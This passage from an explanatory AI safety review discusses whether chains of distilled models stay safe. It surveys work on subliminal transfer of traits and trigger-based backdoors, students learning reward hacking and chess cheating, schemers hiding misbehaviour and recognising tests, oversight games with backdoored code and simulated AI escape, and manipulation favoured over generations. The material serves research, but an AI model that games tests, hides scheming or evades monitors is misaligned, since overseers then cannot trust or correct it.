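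In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass a teacher model's safety on to three smaller models, but mostly made them less safe. They had the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, answer about 28,000 jailbreak prompts (requests meant to get harmful answers out of a model) in ten languages, then trained the smaller models on its answers. The table gives the share of 3,150 other jailbreak prompts that drew a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o. The teacher's share was 3.1%.

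| Student | Before training | Trained on all the teacher's answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increase was not statistically significant for Llama, but it was for the other two students. Gemma ended up far less safe than its teacher or its own starting point. All three students also lost four to eight percentage points on grade-school mathematics, so two of them clearly became both weaker and worse behaved. Larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, got worse too, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

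About a third of o1-mini's answers were "boundary refusals", which safely discuss the sensitive subject instead of simply declining. Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training, though it also meant training on less data. Boundary refusals may well be the teacher's best conduct, but a student that copies the discussion without the judgement behind it could easily end up less safe.

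These students trained only on answers to jailbreak prompts, and they already had safety training that a narrow set of new examples could erode. A developer who also distilled the teacher's ordinary work might lose less safety. Training on the teacher's probabilities may not help, since Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which it damaged safety more than training on text did.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

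Bad conduct that the check missed can reach the student through training examples that show it, but it can also get through when none do. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this second route in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. A researcher gives the teacher a trait, for instance with a standing instruction to love a certain animal, and has it do something unrelated, such as continuing sequences of numbers. The student, a copy of the same original model without the instruction, trains on those sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, it then names the teacher's more often than it did before. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) notes that this happens even after a filter has removed every explicit reference to the animal.

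*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a smaller experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which there is no text that could hide a message. The teacher is a network that classifies handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no meaning. Training it on digits also changes the extra outputs, because all the outputs share the network's earlier layers. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then learns to match only the extra outputs, on artificial inputs. The student still gains some of the teacher's ability to classify digits, even though its training includes no digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

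Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose that training moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. If the student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs, under a squared-error loss, it moves by

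$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If $\Delta$ came from a gradient step that strengthened the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step also strengthens that preference or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged.

A made-up network with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows why the shared start matters. Both parameters begin at zero. The network's output on number tasks is $a + b$, and its preference for owls is $b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $b$ to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. A student trained to match that output changes both parameters equally and ends at $a = b = 0.05$. It then matches the teacher's number output exactly and has half the teacher's preference for owls. If the student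 were a different network, with number output $a - b$, the same training would take it to $a = 0.05$ and $b = -0.05$, lowering its preference for owls.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the student's first small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) point out that the student's later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's. The theorem also sets no minimum on how much passes from teacher to student, so experiments have to measure that.

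Researchers disagree about how a teacher's traits pass to the student. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to a small set of positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of the loss mostly stopped the transfer. Tang and colleagues found that in some small models, much of the signal was in how often the teacher chose each number. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws at the same frequencies, and students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference. Either way, each token is harmless by itself, so a filter that looks for bad content has nothing to remove.

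*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. A developer who tests the student only for the teacher's known faults could miss the related trait.

### Refusals, cheating and backdoors

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on refusals, which matter more for safety than a liking for owls. They used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs, to make two teachers less likely to refuse. They then had the teachers answer harmless prompts and trained copies of the original, unsteered models on the answers. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

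| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

At the highest steering strength, the Qwen student inherited 61% of its teacher's deterioration and the Llama student 32%. The Llama figure is less reliable because 19% of that teacher's outputs had become incoherent. At moderate strengths, the Llama student hardly changed. Konig and colleagues didn't test steering in random directions, so part of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher in general rather than from weakening its refusals.

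At every strength that did serious damage, the teacher was worse than its student. An ordinary safety test of the teacher would have revealed the problem, so subliminal learning is most dangerous for faults that such tests don't find. The clearest case is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to see it.

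Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained three teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. They had the teachers continue number sequences, kept the half of the sequences most characteristic of each teacher, and trained students from the same base model on about 90,000 of them. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. With male names or no names, the rate was zero. The students also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teachers had not trained on.

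The main students learned from the teachers' probabilities for each token. The backdoor also passed to a student trained on ordinary text, but that took 4.5 million sequences, and the student peaked at 17.0% and ended training at 8.5%. Someone distilling a general assistant would easily have that much data, though few would select it for being characteristic of the teacher.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at a chess game it could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers cheated in at most 7.3%, so training on number sequences doesn't by itself explain the increase. Each student's rate comes from only 64 games.

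Abilities can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated training data. One teacher had learned to count letters with 95.2% accuracy, and a student trained on its answers to unrelated instructions improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. The student stayed below its teacher, which is consistent with a capability bound. But a developer can't rely on leaving a subject out of the training data to keep the student from acquiring a dangerous skill in it.

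Dubiński and colleagues regard their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but don't claim to know how common it is. They chose some settings because these strengthened the effect, and they don't know why transfer is strong in some cases and weak in others.

### Whether a different base model blocks the transfer

Early results suggested that using different base models for the teacher and student would be an easy way to keep unwanted traits from transferring. Cloud and colleagues found that a liking for owls didn't transfer between different base models, and the letter-counting skill didn't pass from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student either. That student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control, although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a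 starting point, because only then will the same internal structures connect a preference to the same odd pattern of numbers.

Tang and colleagues show it isn't strictly necessary. They trained many students on number sequences from teachers with animal preferences, using small Pythia models that differed in starting weights, pretraining data order, or both. They counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

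| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A different starting point therefore greatly weakened the transfer in a typical run. A bad run was still possible, since the largest increase between models that differed in both respects was 61.1 points. The strongest results often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined, which a developer would probably notice.

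In on-policy distillation, where the teacher grades text that the student writes, the protection was much weaker. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the teacher built from a different model passed on more than a teacher built from the student's own base model. Some of this transfer wasn't very hidden, because the teacher's probabilities favoured animal names even though the text contained no animals, and the student could learn from those probabilities. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter teacher to a 410-million-parameter student. A developer could do the same for a simple preference, but it's harder to see which tokens to remove for something like a tendency to deceive.

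A broad set of prompts may also weaken the protection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits transferred between models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. Training a general-purpose successor requires that kind of data.

Changing the training method is not a dependable safeguard either. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect only when researchers trained a small set of added parameters with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. But Tang and colleagues later found it when they trained all of a model's parameters with plain gradient descent. They also found that the strength of a teacher's preference doesn't fully predict how much of it the student acquires. One change in how they instilled the preference made it stronger in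 the teacher but weaker in the student.

### Correct answers that teach cheating

Reasoning can contain bad habits that the final answers don't show. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is about reward hacking, getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a set of tests, one of them wrong. To pass them all, a program had to treat the wrong test as a special case.

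The teacher was GPT-4o-mini, instructed to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It hacked in 28% of its attempts. The researchers sampled ten attempts per problem, selected honest solutions, and removed the few remaining hacks by automatic and manual checks, which left 146 examples. They trained the same model on these examples with the instruction deleted from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before. A second model trained on the same solutions with the instruction left in place hacked less often.

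The most likely cause is the reasoning that came with the solutions. About half of the examples mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, even though every example ended in an honest program. Because the instruction had been deleted, the model was learning to think about the tests without being told to. Subliminal learning may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other OpenAI models also hacked more when trained on the same data without the instruction than with it. Compared with before training, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less.

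An exact imitator of the filtered data would never hack, so the limit on what filtering can do to a teacher's outputs still holds. But with 146 examples, the student was far from imitating them exactly. It learned their general tendencies, including a focus on the tests. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the reasoning removed, and the post covers only one kind of programming task.

Deleting the reasoning would make an amplified teacher harder to imitate, so a developer may have to keep the reasoning and filter it too. Tests of the teacher also need to include the special instruction, since GPT-4o-mini behaves differently without it.

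### A fresh start leaves some things behind

The most encouraging evidence comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove a particular ability from a model. Most methods only suppress the ability, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) tested whether distillation can make the removal last.

The researchers first trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other started with random weights. Both came to match their teacher almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that started as the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly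 as the English-only model did. The two students had very different latent capabilities because of their starting weights, even though their outputs were nearly the same.

An English-only teacher is hard to make because someone has to sort all the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with each of three standard unlearning methods and distilled each result into a student that started from random weights. The students were much harder to retrain in Korean than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as hard as a model that had never seen the language. Results were similar when they suppressed multiplication and division, except that distillation helped less with one of the three methods, which had left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep.

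To reduce the cost of starting again, they also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by distillation. The student's starting parameters are

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing of the old model left). More damage made the removal more durable and the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining from scratch on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute. A test on a 2-billion-parameter model with knowledge relevant to weapons also made relearning slower, but the model scored about 5% lower on general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute that loss to a very short repair stage.

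This supports the third premise only in part. The fresh student didn't acquire Korean, because its teacher no longer wrote Korean. These experiments didn't test whether a student would inherit a bad habit that still influences its teacher's outputs. They do suggest that a fresh student won't acquire abilities that the teacher has but never uses in the training data, provided the data doesn't transmit them subliminally.

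### Why distillation might or might not remove bad propensities

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers a harder case, in which a developer wants to keep the abilities of a capable model that may be scheming, but not its aims. His main example is a model that became capable through reinforcement learning on tasks where it often hacked the reward. The developer would take the base model from before the reinforcement learning and train it on selected outputs of the capable model.

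He sees reason for hope because the developer now has much more choice of training data. The original training had to use whatever tasks produced the abilities, including tasks that rewarded cheating. The capable model can now demonstrate the same abilities on other tasks, and the developer can discard any outputs that look like cheating. If the scheming came from the rewarded cheating, the student may not acquire it. More speculatively, the student might imitate a range of schemers instead of becoming a single consistent one, and some of these would make mistakes that people could detect.

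Greenblatt also gives several reasons why this might fail:

- The outputs may contain bad conduct too subtle for any filter, such as research that the model has deliberately spoiled.
- Harmless outputs may contain so much information about the model that wrote them that training recreates its internal structure, aims included. Subliminal learning makes this more plausible, though the experiments on it used much simpler traits.
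- Scheming may come from something other than bad examples. If training a clever model to perform well usually produces a schemer, the student will become one whatever its teacher was like. Greenblatt thinks this case may be basically hopeless.

Greenblatt proposes a way to catch the first problem. The student starts distillation honest but too weak to recognise subtle sabotage, and by the end it can recognise the sabotage but may lie about it. In between, it might understand an example and still answer truthfully, so the developer could put the most suspicious examples last and keep asking the student about them. He supports these ideas with reasoning and reports no experiments.

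Checking the teacher helps least with the last item on his list. No one has tested it directly for scheming, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues saw a mild version of a student behaving differently from its teacher. Their training data contained no Swahili or Javanese. After training, Qwen gave fewer nonsensical answers in these languages and more harmful ones, apparently because it had become more fluent. Llama was trained on the same teacher answers and gave slightly fewer harmful ones, so the difference must have come from the students.

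### What a different starting point costs

In Greenblatt's example, the student is the same base model that the teacher was trained from. He expects distilling the results of reinforcement learning back into that model to take very little compute compared with the reinforcement learning itself. But the student and teacher then share starting weights, and when students train on text, hidden traits have passed most reliably between models that do.

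Choosing a different pretrained model would probably weaken that channel, at least for training on text. But the developer would then have to check the new model's own conduct and couldn't assume it would respond well to the teacher's examples. All the students in the refusal experiments came from different model families than their teacher, and their results ranged from almost no change to a fourfold increase in harmful answers.

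A student that starts from random weights has no existing habits, but it has to learn everything from the teacher's outputs. Greenblatt expects this to take less compute than the original pretraining, but he doesn't know how much less. For instance, he is unsure whether distillation could reproduce the base model of GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the compute. Lee and colleagues' repair method saves compute by keeping part of the old model, but this may also preserve part of the channel for hidden traits.

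Inheriting good conduct may depend on the same channel. The theorem about shared starts applies to any change in the teacher, so a shared start should help a student absorb its teacher's honesty as well as its faults, including in situations that the training data doesn't cover. Researchers have mostly measured the transfer of arbitrary preferences and bad behaviour, so nobody knows how much good conduct a developer gives up by choosing a different start for the student.

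Greenblatt points out that cheap distillation lets a developer try again whenever a student turns out badly. Retrying helps only if the test is good. Suppose one training run in five produces a good student, and the test passes every good student and 10% of the bad ones. A developer who trains only one student has an 8% chance of accepting a bad one. If the developer keeps training new students until one passes, the chance rises to 29%.

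## Whether smaller steps are safer, and what a chain of them adds up to

The fourth premise is that people, or the previous generation of models, can check a slightly more capable student more reliably than a much more capable one. Tests that worked on the teacher will probably still work on a student that does similar things in similar ways. The checker also doesn't have to judge work far beyond its ability. If the student's proofs are only slightly harder than its teacher's, the teacher can probably follow them and find most of the mistakes.

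Distillation gives a further reason to expect smaller steps to be safer. If the student M′ can't exceed the amplified teacher Amp(M), the developer can use Amp(M) to check M′, and the checker is at least as capable as the model it examines. This no longer holds once the developer runs many copies of M′ or adds search, because Amp(M) then has to judge a system that may be stronger than itself. In AlphaGo Zero, for example, search played better with each improved network.

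### When a small gain opens new options

A small rise in a student's scores can come with a large change in what it can try. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* mentions a box-moving agent that does what people want as long as it can't look more than 16 moves ahead. Looking one move further is a small improvement, but it could be enough for the agent to find a plan people don't want.

Alignment is relative to the tasks a model performs and the policies it can choose among. A check can show that a model behaves well on its current tasks using the policies now available to it, and even by the critique's account, some process could probably preserve this in the next model. But people build the next model to do more, so it also needs to behave well on tasks and with policies that the earlier check didn't cover. A strict capability bound would help with the policies, because a student whose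 capabilities stay within its teacher's has few policies that the teacher lacked. It wouldn't help with new tasks, or with what the student can do once it is amplified in turn.

The most worrying new option is recognising tests. Suppose a student would misbehave if it thought nobody was watching, and a developer runs it through 20 test scenarios. To pass, it has to recognise all 20. If it recognises each with a probability of 0.9, it passes about 12% of the time, and at 0.99 it passes about 82% of the time. A nine-point improvement in a skill the developer may not measure therefore makes a fairly good check a poor one.

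This example also shows how small steps can help. The first model in a chain that can recognise tests at all will probably do it unreliably, so a developer who checks that model has a good chance of catching it. The developer would lose that chance by skipping from a model that never recognises tests to one that nearly always does. But nobody knows how quickly the skill develops, and a step that looks small on general benchmarks could cover the whole change from 0.9 to 0.99.

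### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap between checker and checked. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini that tries to defeat it. Every model plays both roles and gets a separate Elo rating for each. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

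$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

They then compare these ratings with each model's general Elo on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expect a curve with three parts. A model too weak to understand the game gains nothing from a small increase in general ability, a stronger one improves steadily, and a model that already plays perfectly can't improve further. They find this pattern in a simple counting game. For the four oversight games, they calculate the chance that oversight succeeds when the target Houdini is 400 general Elo points above the first Guard, allowing intermediate models where these help.

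| Game | The Guard's job | Who gains from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards only | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find a hidden killer among the players | Both, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Mostly Guards | 9.4% |

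In Debate, two models defend opposite answers for three rounds, and the judge decides from the transcript alone. Debate's 51.7% is the highest of the four results but is only slightly above the 50% a judge would score by guessing, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games.

In Mafia, five villagers discuss and vote each day on which player to eliminate, while a hidden opponent eliminates one of them each night. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company and the model monitoring it each propose five actions a month, and a third model narrates what happens. After five months, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped. Stronger models were hardly better at escaping, perhaps because the models all used similar strategies.

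Backdoor Code is the game closest to checking a student's work. The Houdini alters a competition-level program so that it still passes its original tests but fails on one input the Houdini chooses. The Guard gives five verdicts, and the majority decides. More capable Houdinis won more often, but only because they wrote working backdoors more often. Those backdoors were no harder to spot than the ones weaker models wrote. The unfavourable trend in this game therefore partly reflects coding ability, and it might flatten once every Houdini can write a working backdoor.

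The 400-point figures are extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a spread of only 274 points, and Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines assuming that no rating levels off. The models also deceived only because a prompt told them to. And a developer can run many trials before trusting a student, so the success rate in one game differs from the chance of judging the student correctly. A Guard that catches each attempt 10% of the time will catch at least one of ten independent attempts 65% of the time. Repeated trials help only if the missed attempts do no lasting harm and the student doesn't save its misbehaviour for the one occasion that matters.

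### How the best number of steps is found

A developer can cover a large capability gap with a chain of models, where each Houdini that passes becomes the next Guard. Adding models makes each gap smaller, so each Guard is more likely to win, but the chain succeeds only if every Guard wins. Engels and colleagues multiply the Guards' probabilities of winning to get the chain's probability of success, and they calculate it for every number of steps from 1 to 20.

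In the simplest case, one point of general Elo adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. Let $\Delta$ be the total gap and $A$ the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. Their formula then amounts to

$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

With a gap of 800 points and a Guard's advantage of 400, the results are as follows.

| Steps | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every Guard wins |
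|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps are safest, and twenty are barely safer than one, because the risk of each step doesn't fall to zero as the steps get smaller. This Guard loses one game in eleven even against a Houdini of equal general ability, so each extra step adds another chance to lose.

If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, adding intermediate steps only lowers its chance of winning. With a gap of 400 points, the Guard wins 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two. When the game strongly favours the Guard, the best number of steps for a gap of $\Delta$ points approaches $\Delta \ln(10)/400$, or one step for about every 174 points.

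In this model, the Guard's advantage matters more than the number of steps. Raising $A$ from 400 to 800 in the example lifts the best result from 33% to 88%, with five steps. The amplified teacher or tools for inspecting the student's internal workings might provide such an advantage. But the advantage has to be in the game itself. In the Backdoor Code results, extra general ability helped the Guards only a little, so a more capable checker would not necessarily be much better at finding faults.

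One side's advantage over the other can also change along the chain. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, Guards gain more than Houdinis from general ability, so longer chains work better as the total gap grows. In Backdoor Code, Guards start ahead but Houdinis catch up. In that game, two steps are best over a limited range of gaps. Beyond that range a single step does better, though its chance of success is low.

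Engels and colleagues played only single games and used the results to calculate how chains would perform, assuming that the steps are independent. In their earlier experiment, Burns and colleagues ran an actual chain, and the intermediate models helped on chess puzzles but not with predicting preferences. This result also suggests that the value of small steps depends on the task.

### Whether a chain corrects its own drift

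In the game model, one failed check ruins the chain. Clymer, whose plan has each system build its own successor, expects good systems to repair some of the damage. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. A large push can knock the ball out, but it rolls back after a small one. By this comparison, alignment recovers from a small change if the models have time to find and fix what the change broke. He says he doesn't know whether the comparison holds in practice.

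In the discussion of his plan, Clymer gave Yudkowsky a concrete version. Developers would train an AI to simulate Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of that AI would build and check a simulator of Yudkowsky working for six months, and so on up to many decades. Eight doublings would reach 64 years. Clymer argued that because each successor does work only slightly beyond what its predecessor could test, the successor's behaviour should change sharply only if it was faking good conduct during the tests. Each generation would therefore mainly have to check its successor for faking. He also suggested keeping a varied population of simulators, which would tend to go wrong in different ways and could notice one another's faults.

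Yudkowsky replied by imagining a group of people with an IQ of 60 controlling a group with an IQ of 80, which controls one with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. He asked whether those at the bottom would really be in charge and get honest reports. Clymer answered that he expected trust, but not control, to last along the chain. The first people couldn't stop the last simulators from doing harm, but they would have reason to believe that the simulators wouldn't want to do any.

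Yudkowsky also doubted the start of the chain, because he thinks a model able to simulate him would already be dangerous. Clymer accepted that such a model might be dangerous by default, and said that preventing this in the early models is the main problem to solve. Clymer's argument for small steps therefore depends on starting with a trustworthy model, which the small steps themselves don't provide.

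A Redwood Research post describes a similar hope, a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AI systems that people rely on need only be aligned and wise enough to make their successors more aligned and wiser, so that the improvement continues by itself. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but finds it unclear how the basin works and how hard it is to reach. The post also mostly assumes that the first systems aren't scheming.

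Staying in the basin takes effort, which Redwood Research compares with the effort spent on making models more capable. Safety might need a negligible amount of work by comparison, or ten times as much. Redwood's post puts the AI systems' chance of managing the risks above 90%, given a good start and a lead of about a month over outside threats, such as rival AI projects. A chain of many slow checks might not fit into that lead. If each check takes people three weeks, 50 steps take almost three years. Models could do the checks faster, but the chain would then depend on their judgement sooner.

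### Aligned parts and the whole

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the way Clymer's simulators gain ability. He argued that some computations have to happen in sequence, so many copies working for three months can't in general do what one person does in six. Handing work from one copy to the next doesn't fully solve this, because each copy can pass on only a small part of what it has learned. He added that Ought, a research organisation, had tried roughly this kind of division of labour years earlier and that it hadn't worked.

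A developer could get around these limits by giving every copy a trivial job, such as acting as one logic gate in a computer. Wentworth answered that combining safe parts in this way doesn't in general produce a safe whole. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best and said he had used it mainly to illustrate how trust could pass along a chain.

Yudkowsky had made the same argument about Christiano's plan in 2018. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines training many good people to operate the parts of a computing machine by hand. If the machine ran a dangerous program, their good character wouldn't stop it, because none of them would understand what the machine was doing. Letting them depart from the instructions when they saw something wrong wouldn't help either. He asks how agents who each work for only a day, long enough to learn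 algebra, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they do it without understanding the method, he doesn't see how their good intentions could govern its use.

Christiano replied that he had never relied on the idea that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing misaligned optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out such optimisation between them, in which case the plan would not have helped. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide intellectual work into parts, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks.

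His reply gives a reason why the whole might be safe, but someone has to show that each combination introduces no harmful optimisation. Testing Amp(M) directly avoids having to infer the safety of the whole from the safety of its parts, but Yudkowsky's example shows why such testing may be hard. If nobody inside the system understands its output, people outside may not understand it either.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

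The fifth premise is that safe steps add up to a safe chain. Suppose each step preserves alignment with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a failure. After 50 steps, the probability that the last model is still aligned is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

To raise the chain's chance of success to 95%, each step would need a failure rate of about one in 1,000. Developers would need to see about 3,000 similar hand-offs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. No developer will have such a record before starting, so it would have to justify the rate with an argument about how the steps work.

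Cutting a step into smaller pieces reduces the total risk only if the risk of each step falls faster than its size. Ten steps that each fail 1% of the time carry a total risk of about 9.6%. One large step that fails 9% of the time is slightly safer and needs only one check.

Engels and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to repeated oversight in which any failure means permanent loss of control. If the chance of failure is $f$ each time, the probability of having kept control falls to one half after

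$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\log(1/2)}{\log(1 - f)}$$

rounds. At 1% this is about 69 rounds, and at 10% it is fewer than seven.

A guarantee about filtered training data also weakens with repetition. If a filter accepts a fifth of the outputs, one round can make a bad output at most five times as likely. An output that starts with a probability of one in a million could therefore reach 39% after eight rounds. After nine, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer excludes anything. This worst case assumes the filter always accepts the bad output, but a developer who doesn't know what the flaw is can't rule that out.

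### What a fresh check changes

A developer who tests every new model can rely on a measurement instead of a guarantee inherited from earlier models. If the developer examines 30,000 of the student's outputs and finds nothing wrong, the rate of bad outputs is probably below one in 10,000, however many rounds of filtering came before. The next round can raise that limit to one in 2,000, but the developer then measures again, so the limit doesn't grow with the length of the chain. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean outputs at every step.

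Checks can further improve the odds of preserving alignment. Suppose 1% of steps introduce a fault, later models inherit it, and each check finds a fault 90% of the time. Whenever a check finds one, the developer goes back to a sound model and tries again. If each check has an independent chance of finding the fault, an old fault is very unlikely to last. The final model is then faulty only about 0.1% of the time, usually because of a fault introduced in the last step.

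Suppose instead that every check finds the same 90% of faults and misses the same 10%. A single check is as good as before, but repeating it never catches the faults it missed. Over 50 steps, the chance that at least one fault the checks can't detect enters the chain is about 5%, roughly 45 times as high as before. The chance may be even higher, because a faulty model that helps to check its successors can protect the fault.

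Distillation makes shared blind spots likely. Clymer hoped for checkers that fail in different ways, but in a distillation chain each checker learned from the one before. If the first teacher can't recognise a certain kind of sabotage, a good imitation of it probably can't either. Adding models from other families, and people who work from different evidence, would make the checks less alike. A developer could also keep some tests out of the chain, so that no model in it has trained on them or helped write them.

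Safety also depends on what the developer does when a model fails a test. One participant in the discussion of Clymer's plan objected that training a model against signs of scheming would mostly teach it to hide them. Another answered that the developer could use the test only to decide which models to discard, and then train a new model by a different method. This gives the model much less opportunity to learn how to beat the test. Some pressure toward deception remains, because the developer would still keep a model that passed by hiding its scheming.

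*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes how this pressure could build over generations. Suppose a person asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops at the first plan they like. Distilling this process favours models that produce likeable plans quickly. After a few rounds, according to the critique, the models could be extremely good at manipulating the person, who now depends on the same models to detect manipulation. In its view, any imperfect test of alignment will gradually select models that are good at passing the test. It compares the whole chain to a random walk, in which every step satisfies some local test but nothing guides the steps towards a good end point.

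The strength of this effect depends on how often the developer selects and what they select for. Selection is weak if the developer copies the teacher's outputs unfiltered and rarely rejects a student. Repeatedly filtering for answers that people like is much closer to the case the critique describes.

### Loss of quality over generations

Models can also get less capable along a chain, because each student sees only a finite sample of its teacher's outputs. Suppose a teacher uses an unusual method in 1% of its answers to one type of problem, and the student trains on 100 answers sampled from the teacher for that type. The chance that none of the 100 uses the method is 37%. If none does, a student that copies the frequencies in its data will never use the method, and neither will the models that learn from it.

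If each student copies its sample exactly and nothing favours one method over another, a method's share stays the same on average, because luck can make it more common as well as rarer. But variety still declines until only one method survives. The chance that two random answers use different methods falls by an average of 1% per generation, to about 61% of its original value after 50 generations.

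Shumailov and colleagues trained models on the outputs of earlier models, generation after generation, and found that rare features of the original data disappeared first. They named this problem model collapse in 2023. Keeping a tenth of the original text in a language model's training data made the decline much smaller.

For a chain of successors, this loss is mainly a problem for usefulness, because a chain gains capability by finding rare successes and teaching them to the next model. But good conduct can be rare too. A teacher might stop to ask for permission only in situations that rarely appear in the training data, and a student could lose that habit without scoring lower on ordinary tests.

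Later work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that much depends on whether new data replaces the old or adds to it. A simple case shows why. Each generation learns a number by averaging $m$ noisy examples from the generation before, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. If each batch replaces the last, the errors accumulate, and after $n$ generations the expected squared error is $n\sigma^2/m$. If every generation averages all the batches so far, the new batch counts for only $1/n$ of the total, and the expected squared error is

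$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

After 50 generations, replacing the data has multiplied the original error by 50, and adding to it has multiplied the error by about 1.6.

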